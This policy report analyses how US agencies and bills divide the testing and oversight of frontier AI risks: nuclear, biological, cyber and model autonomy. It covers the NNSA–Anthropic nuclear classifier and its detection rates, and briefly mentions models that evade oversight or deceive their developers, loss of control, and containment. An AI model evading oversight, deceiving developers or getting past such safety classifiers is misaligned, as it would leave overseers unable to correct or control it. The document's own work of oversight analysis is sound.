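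Their main reason was that the bureau already received test results under Biden's order. It also knew about AI and chips from its export control work and had contacts at the companies that supply computing power. But they warned that the next administration might end the reporting requirement, and Trump rescinded the order seven months later. The bureau also enforces rules, so a company might hesitate to describe a dangerous model to an office that could restrict its sale. That worry became more concrete in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against a frontier model.

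CISA has experience sharing cyber threat warnings with companies and most of the relevant agencies, and its parent department can exempt some advisory meetings from openness rules. It would have been a strong choice in 2024, but it is a weaker one now because it has a third fewer staff and would also have to lead two working groups.

The Energy Department's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies had access to the national laboratories and their classified testing facilities, but Kraprayoon and colleagues thought it was much smaller than the alternatives. The office then disappeared from the department's organisation chart in the 2025 reorganisation. *DOE Releases Updated Agency Structure and Organization Chart* (McDonald, Hantson and colleagues, 2025) says it became the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps. FedScoop suggested that a new office for AI and quantum computing might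 have taken over some of its functions.

That leaves CAISI, which now looks like the best of the four. It isn't a regulator, and it knows frontier models well, which matters because the coordinator itself would have to deal with model autonomy. But the coordinator's $8 million would nearly double CAISI's budget, and CAISI has no permanent leader. It would also sometimes sort reports about models it had tested itself. If an outside researcher found something CAISI had missed, its staff might be slow to treat the report as urgent.

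If no agency could take the job, Kraprayoon and colleagues suggested a non-profit such as MITRE, which runs research centres for the government, or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that an outside body might not need a new law and could probably hire more easily. It would still need an exemption from antitrust law if it passed information between competing companies.

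In their 2024 AI roadmap, a bipartisan group of senators instead asked Congress to consider an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a kind of body that many industries use to exchange warnings about threats. Companies usually run these centres. O'Brien and colleagues objected that information about weapons capabilities needed government-level security. They also feared that a centre for AI risks in general would get so many reports that it might be slow to notice the most important ones.

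O'Brien and colleagues admitted that the senators' text was too short to show how broad the proposed centre would be. Their objection is convincing for a model that can help design a pathogen, but less so for ordinary security flaws in AI systems, which companies can often fix among themselves. Kraprayoon and colleagues accepted that industry centres might handle those flaws. The two bodies could coexist as long as people who found a problem knew which one to contact.

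### Company burden, secrecy and gradual change

Compulsory reporting would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only a few large companies could afford to build. Those companies already ran the tests. They would have to share the results, but the plan wouldn't restrict what they built or sold. Kraprayoon and colleagues gave these reasons in response to the objection that reporting would burden companies and slow innovation. The government could lower the threshold to 10²⁵ if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power.

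This works less well for the biological scenario than for the cyber one. A specialised tool for designing viruses would probably need far less computing power than a general-purpose frontier model, so its developer would have no duty to report. Biden's order dealt with this by setting a threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower. A similar rule could bring in university laboratories and small companies, which would find the paperwork harder to handle than OpenAI or Google would. Good coverage of biology would therefore mean a heavier burden, but the memo's answer to the burden objection assumes a light one.

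Companies worry that the government will leak their trade secrets, and everyone should worry about a database of models' most dangerous capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues wanted the coordinator to collect only the information it needed and to use the existing trade secrets exemption in freedom of information law. Some details would stay with the coordinator or the lead agency.

Sending each report to a whole group would share it with many people. The biological group has 11 named members besides its lead, and the members common to all groups could bring that to 16, not counting any companies. A lead agency could tell fewer members at first, but the others would then lose some of the early warning the system was meant to give them.

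Involving more outside researchers presents a similar trade-off, because they would find more dangerous capabilities but also increase the chance that someone publishes the findings. O'Brien and colleagues suggested incentives for private disclosure. They also wanted developers to state how quickly they would respond to reports, so that fewer researchers would lose patience and go public.

Several of the interviewed experts also worried that danger might build up through many small improvements, none big enough to set off an alarm. O'Brien and colleagues agreed and cited this as a reason for permanent working groups, which could follow small changes that would never reach the National Security Council. They expected that closer monitoring would be needed later. Kraprayoon and colleagues likewise proposed starting with a "fire alarm" for sudden jumps and expanding it once there was firmer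 evidence of a threat to national security.

Starting small made sense in June 2024, when Kraprayoon and colleagues saw no immediate concern about the models available then. Claude Mythos Preview has since provided the kind of evidence they were waiting for, so a coordinator set up now would have reason to begin with the closer monitoring. In the biological scenario, each version of the tool produced more workable designs than the one before, but the first report came only when outside researchers drew out the dangerous ability. An agency that had tracked the share of workable designs could have started on DNA screening several versions earlier, though it would have needed regular access to the tool and more staff than the $8 million budget allows.

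## The orders and laws that assign AI risks to departments

The proposed coordinator doesn't exist, but two presidents have assigned parts of its work to existing departments through executive orders and memoranda, which a president can issue or cancel quickly. Biden made the first full division of the work in two documents, in 2023 and 2024. By June 2026 Trump had cancelled both, although he gave some of the same jobs back to the same agencies.

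### What each instrument can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to officials in the executive branch. Each one has a number, appears in the Federal Register and cites the legal authority behind it, as Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* explains. Agencies have to obey it, but it can't give them money or powers that Congress hasn't granted. Trump's first order on AI, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), ends with the usual provisions that agencies carry it out only as far as their funds allow and that nobody gains a right to enforce it in court. The president can still complain or fire someone if a department misses a deadline.

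A national security memorandum has much the same force inside the government as an executive order. The main difference is that a president can keep all or part of a memorandum classified. Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI had a classified annex, and Trump ordered one for its replacement. The public text therefore may not show how all the work is divided among agencies.

Congress can do more with a statute. It can put duties on companies, create an office and authorise a budget, though the money usually comes from a separate spending act. A president who dislikes a statute, such as one that sets the sector agencies' duties, can carry it out slowly or badly but can't cancel it.

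Agencies can also make agreements with each other, often called memoranda of understanding, to share data, staff or laboratories. These create no new powers, and courts rarely enforce them. But working-level officials can write them without waiting for the White House, and the agreements can sometimes outlast a well-known presidential order because a new president may never notice them.

| Instrument | Legal force | Money | Publicity | How it ends |
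|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Binds agencies; reaches companies only through powers in existing statutes | None of its own | Public | Any president can revoke it at once |
| National security memorandum | Much the same | None of its own | Partly or wholly secret if the president chooses | Any president can revoke it at once |
| Statute | Binds agencies, companies and the president | Can authorise or provide it | Public | Congress repeals it, a court strikes it down or it expires |
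| Agreement between agencies | Depends mostly on goodwill | One agency can pay another for work | Often unpublished | Either agency can usually withdraw |

### Biden's order of October 2023

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), gave the Energy Department 270 days to plan tools and testbeds (facilities for rigorous, repeatable tests) for evaluating AI models. The tools had to cover nuclear, biological and chemical threats, as well as threats to critical infrastructure and energy security, and had to work on models somewhat more capable than those of the day. The department was to build the tools and testbeds only "to the extent permitted by law and available appropriations", so the size of the programme depended on Congress.

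Homeland Security had 180 days to assess how people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had to consult Energy, the White House science office, AI companies and outside testers, and then tell the president which types of model were dangerous and what rules might help. The department delivered this one-time study in 2024.

The Commerce Department's task affected companies most directly. Biden couldn't impose a reporting duty on them by his own authority, so he used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. Developers of the largest models had to report on:

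- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack;
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour.

Until NIST wrote testing guidance, companies had to report to Commerce any test results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication. Self-replication is one form of model autonomy, but Biden gave no agency the job of addressing it.

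Owners of very large computing clusters, those with a theoretical speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, had to report each cluster's location and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform the 10²⁶ operations that made a model reportable, though training would take longer in practice because clusters run below their theoretical maximum. The government could therefore, in principle, learn that a company had the capacity to train such a model before training began.

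In biology, for example, the order assigned each task to an agency but made no one responsible for the risk as a whole. The Department of Energy was to build the testing tools, and the Department of Homeland Security was to assess the danger. The Defense Department was to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. The order's security provisions mentioned HHS only as a department to consult about the screening.

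### Which agency tested for which risk

Biden's order also called for a national security memorandum on AI, which he signed on 24 October 2024. Memorandum 25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), divided the testing of frontier models much more precisely, by type of risk and by whether the test involved classified information.

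CAISI led unclassified testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for what the memorandum called "system autonomy". Within 180 days, it was to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the companies agreed. The Department of Energy, acting mainly through the NNSA, was responsible for both classified and unclassified testing for nuclear and radiological risks. The NSA was to develop rapid classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks.

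No single agency led classified chemical and biological testing. Energy, Homeland Security and CAISI were to write a plan for it within 210 days, with advice from the Defense Department. Homeland Security would supply knowledge of the threats, and Energy would run a pilot project with suitable laboratories. The plan had to include safeguards so that nobody mistook the tests for work on offensive weapons. In biology, checking whether a model's recipe for a pathogen works can look a lot like developing the pathogen.

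Biden also required any agency that tested a model for safety to send the results to CAISI within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. If an agency found a serious danger, CAISI would normally tell the developer and recommend a remedy. CAISI would also report to the president every year on what the tests had found and whether the developers' fixes had worked.

This gave CAISI part of the coordinating role that O'Brien and colleagues proposed. It would collect the government's own findings, but had no system for taking reports from independent researchers and no standing groups of defenders to send them to. HHS again had no lead role. Its main task was to help other agencies use AI to improve biosecurity, for example by developing screening tools and medical countermeasures.

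Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum. The first deadline for the testing work was 21 February 2025, 120 days after the signing, and the Energy pilot wasn't due until July. So the most detailed division of AI risks that any president had published depended almost entirely on his successor to carry it out.

### The revocation and the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day in office through Executive Order 14148, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The same order revoked many of Biden's other actions. The Defense Production Act stayed in force, so Trump could have issued his own order requiring the same reports from companies, but he didn't.

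Three days later Trump told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's revoked order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the aim of American dominance in AI. Memorandum 25 was an obvious candidate for this review, since Biden had written it because the order called for it. Yet Trump left it formally in place for more than 16 months.

The same instruction gave officials 180 days to write a plan, which the White House published in July 2025 as *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan makes recommendations, which have less legal force than an executive order. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on testing frontier models but pointed out that the plan's value would depend on later orders and on what agencies did with it.

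The plan put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, with help from agencies with expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* noted that this matched a provision in Biden's memorandum. The match was close for biology but not for nuclear risks, which Biden had taken away from CAISI and given to Energy. The plan made no such exception. Because Memorandum 25 was still in force, Energy had the stronger formal claim to nuclear risks, though CAISI's was more recent.

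CAISI was also to lead assessments of foreign models, including searches for backdoors, hidden ways for an outsider to get into or control a system. NIST, with CAISI, was to work with industry on standards for responding to AI incidents. The Defense Department, Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were to lead the sharing of information about vulnerabilities in AI systems. The White House science office was to help DNA suppliers exchange data about suspicious customers. The plan's biosecurity recommendations didn't mention HHS.

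The plan also did not make autonomy one of the risks to test for. It recommended that DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, lead research on understanding and controlling models. That research could eventually help whoever has to deal with a model that evades oversight, but the recommendation doesn't assign that job to anyone.

### Trump's memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which rescinded and replaced Biden's Memorandum 25. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House called the old memorandum "outdated" and said it had burdened the government's use of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers.

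The new memorandum is mainly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) linked it to a White House view that security agencies were adopting the technology too slowly. Agencies have to buy AI faster, use several suppliers and make sure no company can switch off a system the military relies on.

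It also covers testing, but for a different purpose. The Defense Department, through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to propose standard ways to test AI for national security use. Those tests are meant to establish whether a system is secure and does what its government users need. Under Memorandum 25, the tests were meant to show whether anyone with access to a commercial model could use it to build a weapon, which could be possible even with a model that works reliably for intelligence analysts.

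The definition of "AI incident response" has the same emphasis, covering AI systems that malfunction, lose data or come under attack. If a model that was working properly helped someone design a pathogen, that would probably not count as an AI incident.

Trump addressed the memorandum to 15 officials, including the secretaries of Energy, Homeland Security and the Treasury. The secretaries of Commerce and HHS, who had both received Biden's memorandum, were not on the list. The public text names no lead for testing commercial models for chemical, biological or nuclear risks. Cyber risks have a lead only because of Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a few days earlier.

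Trump may have assigned the missing work in the classified annex, which was due by 3 September, or left it to the Action Plan, which he hasn't withdrawn and which still names CAISI. But the plan's 2025 recommendation is a weak basis for telling another department to hand over its test results, and the 30-day rule that required this ended with Memorandum 25.

In mid-2025, when CAISI's future was in doubt, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that Energy, the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies could evaluate the weapons risks of AI instead, according to Horizon. The 2026 memorandum gave Energy several tasks, such as planning for secure computing facilities and helping companies protect their models from theft, but its public text doesn't assign Energy those evaluations.

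### Who led on each risk

The table shows which agency had the lead in testing or assessing models for each risk. "None" marks an empty cell.

| Risk area | Order 14110 (2023) | Memorandum 25 (2024) | Action Plan (2025) | Memorandum 11 (2026), public text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy for testing tools; Homeland Security for the assessment | Energy, through the NNSA | CAISI | None |
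| Biological | Energy for testing tools; Homeland Security for the assessment | CAISI for unclassified tests; classified tests shared | CAISI | None |
| Chemical | Energy for testing tools; Homeland Security for the assessment | CAISI for unclassified tests; classified tests shared | CAISI | None |
| Cyber | Commerce, through NIST, for guidance and benchmarks | CAISI for unclassified tests; NSA for classified tests | CAISI | None |
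| Model autonomy | None | CAISI for unclassified tests | None | None |

Seven of the 20 cells are empty, and three of those are for autonomy. The nuclear row is the most surprising. The Department of Energy has the most obvious claim to nuclear risk, yet in less than three years the public documents assigned it to two departments, then to Energy alone, then to CAISI, then to nobody. An NNSA official who wanted to plan a five-year testing programme would have had trouble knowing which document to base it on.

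### Bills in Congress

A statute could make such assignments last, and members of Congress have proposed several. They have disagreed mostly about which department should get the work and whether testing should be mandatory. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for extreme biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks from AI. The framework would have required developers to notify the government about frontier models and get a licence before releasing them. The senators offered four options for the oversight body: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a committee of several agencies like the one that reviews foreign investment.

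Each option had a weakness. A committee could bring in every kind of expertise, but each member might expect another to act. Commerce had CAISI and the export control office but lacked Energy's weapons laboratories. Energy had the laboratories but little experience regulating software companies. A new agency could combine all of these skills, but it would have to hire its experts away from existing departments and companies.

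The framework was an outline rather than a bill. Romney and his colleagues chose Commerce in a bill they introduced in December 2024, which would have created an office there to review frontier models. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later, and Romney left the Senate at the same time.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chose the Department of Energy instead. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would create a compulsory testing programme there. A developer that released an advanced model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The tests would cover loss of control as well as weapons, so the bill would make the department responsible for risks from AI autonomy. The department has excellent computers and laboratories but no existing duty to deal with a model that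 deceives its developer. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee.

In the House, a bipartisan group led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), it would establish CAISI in law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget. Large developers would have to write plans for managing risks before releasing new models, and report critical safety incidents to CAISI. The draft would also protect whistleblowers, which would remove one of the reasons for silence that O'Brien and colleagues found.

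Under the draft, CAISI would still write only voluntary standards. Companies would have to report incidents to it, but might not have to report a dangerous ability they discovered before anyone had misused it. In return for the new duties, companies would get a three-year block on state laws about developing AI models. The draft had support from both parties, but its prospects were uncertain because the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

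The sponsors had published the text for comment but had not formally introduced it in June. In August one of them, Suhas Subramanyam, was asking for a committee to take up a bill called the FRONTIER Act in September, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he wanted to add language on containing AI. Containment has no obvious department, so it would matter a good deal which agency the clause named.

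Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, and members often attach measures to it that might not pass alone. By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version of the 2027 bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). The House and Senate still had to agree on a single text. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to use the bill to limit how the Defense Department develops and uses AI. Such limits could prevent military accidents and abuses, but they wouldn't settle which department should prepare for a civilian's misuse of a commercial model.

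*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate bill, new in October, that would direct the Secretary of Defense to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The department's position as a customer can make this approach effective, because a company that wants military contracts has a strong reason to comply. If both this bill and the House draft became law, some developers might have to report to two departments, and someone would need to make sure the departments compared the reports.

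### How many of Biden's assignments survived

None of Biden's assignments is still in force under the document that made it. A fairer measure is how many of them Trump gave to the same agency again in a public document. Biden's order and memorandum contained nine main assignments, excluding the classified chemical and biological tests, which had no single lead agency.

| Assignment under Biden | Renewed under Trump? |
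|---|---|
| Energy: testing tools and testbeds for weapons risks | No |
| Homeland Security: weapons assessment | No, but already finished |
| Commerce: compulsory company reports | No |
| CAISI: cyber tests | Yes, in the Action Plan |
| CAISI: biological tests | Yes, in the Action Plan |
| CAISI: chemical tests | Yes, in the Action Plan |
| CAISI: autonomy tests | No |
| Energy: nuclear tests | No |
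| NSA: classified cyber tests | Yes, in Executive Order 14409 |

Four of the nine assignments therefore remained in effect after the administration that made them left office. The number falls to three if CAISI's lead on cyber no longer counts, which is arguable because NIST has only a minor role in Executive Order 14409. The classified annex could raise the number.

An agency that loses an assignment may continue the work. The Department of Energy has a duty under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 to protect secret information about nuclear weapons, so it still has a legal reason to find out whether a model can reveal any. CAISI can also keep testing for autonomy if companies agree, but it has no comparable statutory duty, and its director could drop those tests to save money without disobeying an order.

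## The Energy Department and nuclear risks

Among the risks of dual-use AI, nuclear risk most clearly belongs to one agency, the Energy Department, even though the White House has repeatedly changed which agency should test for it. The department's claim comes from a 1954 law and the secrets its weapons laboratories hold, and no order on AI has changed either.

### Why a company can't write the test

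The Atomic Energy Act creates a category of secrets called Restricted Data, which includes the design of nuclear weapons and the production of the plutonium and enriched uranium inside them. Unlike most government secrets, which an official has to classify, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists until the government declassifies it. Officials have long held that this applies even to ideas that a private citizen works out without seeing secret documents, but the courts have never settled the point. In 1979 the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, to stop it from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

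This makes it very hard for a company to test its own model properly. To find out whether a chatbot can help someone build a nuclear bomb, testers need difficult questions and the right answers. An engineer without a security clearance doesn't know all the answers, and one who does can't lawfully put them in a test for colleagues who lack clearance. Even a question may reveal which problems a bomb designer has to solve. If the model answered correctly, the company's computers might then hold Restricted Data.

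In its late 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that it ran no nuclear or radiological tests itself and relied on the NNSA. The same document describes about ten biological evaluations, many with scores and comparisons with human experts, which outside biologists can read and dispute. The nuclear section is one paragraph long and has no results.

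Besides testing, the NNSA helps to secure nuclear material and has teams that respond to nuclear emergencies, so it could act on a warning. The government also has some legal power over the information, since disclosing Restricted Data can be a crime. Even a group with a perfect bomb design would need plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The case for the NNSA is a little weaker for radiological weapons, or "dirty bombs", which scatter radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Much less of the knowledge about them is secret, so outsiders could test for more of it.

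### How an assessment works

The NNSA began testing Anthropic's models in early 2024 (Anthropic has given both February and April as the start). The first model tested was Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. In that environment, experts can ask the model secret questions without any information reaching Anthropic or the internet.

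The experts then try to get the model to reveal dangerous information or help with a weapon, and judge its answers against what they know. Software may help them. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) describes AI models, run in secure settings, that the department considers critical for assessing the nuclear risks of outside companies' models. Such models could write questions or grade answers much faster than a few cleared experts.

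Afterwards the NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance. The company may learn that a model is worrying in some area but not which answer worried the testers, so the problem is harder to fix.

The initial tests also came late, which is acceptable in a pilot but would not be in a warning system. The pilot programme was due to run until February 2025 and to include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024. If the testers had found something serious, the public would already have been using the model for months.

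### The classifier for nuclear conversations

After a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a safeguard that avoided some of the secrecy. It is a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, as a spam filter does. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, published in August 2025, explains the method. The NNSA listed signs that a conversation might be about developing weapons rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's staff see it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, tested it on invented prompts and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. They repeated this cycle to improve the classifier.

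Anthropic tested the classifier on invented prompts because it couldn't share its users' conversations and the NNSA couldn't share secrets. It used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct.

These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful and 80 were harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones. It raised no false alarms on the harmless prompts, which is encouraging, but with only about 80 of them, the true false-alarm rate could still be more than 3%.

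Even a low false-alarm rate matters because real attempts to build a bomb are so rare. Suppose 100,000 people discuss nuclear topics with Claude and ten of them want a weapon. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the classifier would flag about 1,000 innocent people along with nine or ten dangerous ones. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real traffic, it flagged some people who were only discussing news events in the Middle East. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, identified these as harmless.

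The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were trying out dangerous prompts and didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the results on the invented prompts, though real bomb makers might hide their purpose more carefully.

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who has a background in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's promise "security theater". In the institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, she argued that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot. This is a good objection to any claim that the classifier stops Claude from leaking secrets. It is weaker if a model can combine public facts into something the public doesn't know, and models have become much better at reasoning. The NNSA's test results would do much to settle the argument, but they are secret, so outsiders can't tell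 whether the classifier guards against a real danger or a remote one.

Anthropic offered to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could voluntarily build similar classifiers with the NNSA.

### What changed in 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from its main safety policy without giving a reason. Williams and Freund suggested in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company might now think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones. The weapons evaluations in Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5 also cover only chemical and biological weapons.

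Anthropic may well be right about the size of the risk. But the change makes the NNSA more important, because a company that no longer lists a danger in its policy has less reason to pay for tests or delay a release.

Three days after the policy changed, and for unrelated reasons, Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use Claude without limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore at the time. The following week, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic technology, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for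 NNSA* (2026).

The order was about using Claude rather than testing it, but the NNSA has to run a model to test it, so a review of all contracts and uses could easily include the tests. The ban didn't hold everywhere, since some agencies were using Claude Mythos Preview by April. Still, the NNSA's access to a company's models depends on goodwill on both sides, and a dispute over military contracts can threaten that access. The Atomic Energy Act gives the department control over secrets, but not the right to inspect every new model.

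### Three roles in one department

Besides protecting weapons secrets, the Energy Department helps protect the power grid as the sector agency for energy. Its cybersecurity office leads a testbed at Lawrence Livermore that checks AI models for vulnerabilities, resistance to deliberate attack and suitability for critical energy uses. The tests help grid operators decide whether to trust an AI system, but they are only partly relevant to dual-use capabilities because they don't show whether an outsider could use a commercial model to attack the grid.

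The department is also one of the government's biggest promoters of AI. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, and put the Energy Department at its centre. By the summer of 2026 the mission involved more than 15 agencies and roughly $5 billion in research investment, and the department and its laboratories led 87 projects, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). Two of the weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, led 13 projects between them, according to Horwath's *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (2026).

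The NNSA is just as keen on AI. A week after Trump's order, it asked AI developers and others for ideas on bringing AI into its critical operations. Its administrator, Brandon Williams, spoke of a vision "for America to lead in every aspect of AI", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA requests info on AI capabilities in national security* (2025). In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) presented a flight test vehicle it had developed with the help of AI. It also opened a cloud computing system with Amazon for secret weapons data, the first authorised to serve the whole nuclear weapons enterprise. The NNSA (2026) plans to run its first Genesis work on that system.

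The department therefore tests models from some of the companies it wants to work with. In *Genesis Mission partnership*, Anthropic listed the nuclear classifier among its past projects with the department and said it hoped to expand their arrangements. An official who needs a company's help with Genesis might hesitate to report that the company's newest model is dangerous.

The Atomic Energy Commission is an uncomfortable precedent. It both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power, and critics argued that it was too lenient with the industry. In 1974 Congress split up the commission and gave its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Most of the rest later became part of the Energy Department.

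For nuclear weapons, the conflict of interest looks fairly mild. Keeping weapons secrets is one of the NNSA's oldest duties, and its leaders would be in serious trouble if a chatbot gave one away, so they have a stronger motive to prevent leaks than to please a supplier. The conflict looks stronger for AI autonomy. Brian Spears, technical director of the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, wants a platform that runs "closed, self-reinforcing loops" of research. If the department had to judge whether AI agents could safely work with little supervision, a finding that they could not would count against its own flagship programme.

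### Whether Energy should test for other risks

Supporters of a bigger role can point to the laboratories' broad expertise, classified facilities and, now, experience of testing models. Ten of the laboratories joined TRAINS, the testing taskforce led by CAISI, when it began, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024). Horizon considered the laboratories a plausible home for CAISI's evaluation work if that office shrinks. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make testing at the department compulsory, including tests for loss of control.

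But the secrecy that bomb designs require would be a burden for work on other risks. Developers fix problems faster when they can see exactly what went wrong, and outside researchers can find mistakes in a test when they can read it. CAISI also has closer working relationships with the developers and can discuss unclassified results with them freely.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) made a related criticism of the NSA's new role in cyber testing: if one agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, no outside expert can catch its errors. The NNSA has the same problem, and the law makes it hard to avoid there. Giving the Energy Department responsibility for biology and autonomy as well would extend the problem to areas where it is avoidable.

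The federation's remedy was to use federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's, as independent assessors. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, and their contracts restrict outside work. Most of the Energy Department's laboratories are also federally funded research centres, but the federation named only centres that already work with the defence and security agencies. The Genesis Mission also gives the laboratories closer ties to AI companies, which makes them less obviously independent.

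It is hard to judge how much money and staff the Energy Department devotes to testing outside companies' models. Livermore alone has nearly 10,000 employees, and in September 2025 the department had the world's three fastest supercomputers and AI testbeds at seven facilities, but these figures don't show how many people do this testing. The work appears in one of seven national security entries in the department's AI strategy, with no headcount or cost. The experts best able to recognise a dangerous answer are probably weapons designers, whose main job is to look after the existing stockpile, so only a handful may be free to test models.

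The laboratories could help with other risks without the department owning those risks. Private contractors run nearly all of the laboratories, which already do work for other agencies, so CAISI could pay Los Alamos for a classified biological test and remain responsible for dealing with the result. CAISI's budget is small, though, so it couldn't afford many such tests.

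## The health department and biological risks

Biological weapons have no bottleneck comparable to that of nuclear weapons, which depend on scarce materials and on secrets that one department guards. Dangerous microbes occur naturally, hospitals and universities handle them every day, and much of the science is in published papers.

The government has built its defences around the different ways an outbreak can start. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks natural epidemics, and the Agriculture Department handles animal and crop diseases. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and other funders oversee the research they fund. The FBI investigates attacks, and the Defense Department prepares for enemy weapons. In the first days of an outbreak, nobody may know how it started, so several agencies have good reason to act.

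Suppose an AI model can help someone design or produce a pathogen. American agencies have six chances to prevent the harm or limit it:

| Step | Main US bodies | Basis of their authority |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | CAISI | Voluntary agreements |
| Screening DNA orders | NIST for standards; funding agencies for enforcement | Funding condition |
| Overseeing laboratories | CDC and Agriculture for listed pathogens; NIH and other funders for risky research | Law for listed pathogens; funding condition for the rest |
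| Detecting an outbreak | CDC and state health departments | State law for doctors' reports; mostly voluntary sharing with CDC |
| Developing vaccines and drugs | HHS's preparedness office | Law |
| Investigating the crime | FBI | Law |

HHS, which includes the CDC and the NIH, has a large part in the four middle steps but no formal role in the first, where a warning would give it the most time.

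### Testing models and measuring the danger

No law requires a developer to test a model for biological risks before releasing it. CAISI's tests are voluntary, and no public order now assigns the classified tests to the Energy Department's weapons laboratories. The Center for Health Security wanted CAISI to concentrate on abilities that could cause a pandemic, because testing for dozens of lesser dangers would cost too much. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* proposed that CAISI also test specialised biological design tools, including non-commercial ones.

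It is hard to say how much danger these tests would find. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Rebecca Hersman (2026) cites a benchmark in which frontier models outperformed 94% of expert virologists. But she points out that the benchmark measures knowledge, and that making a weapon also takes practical skill.

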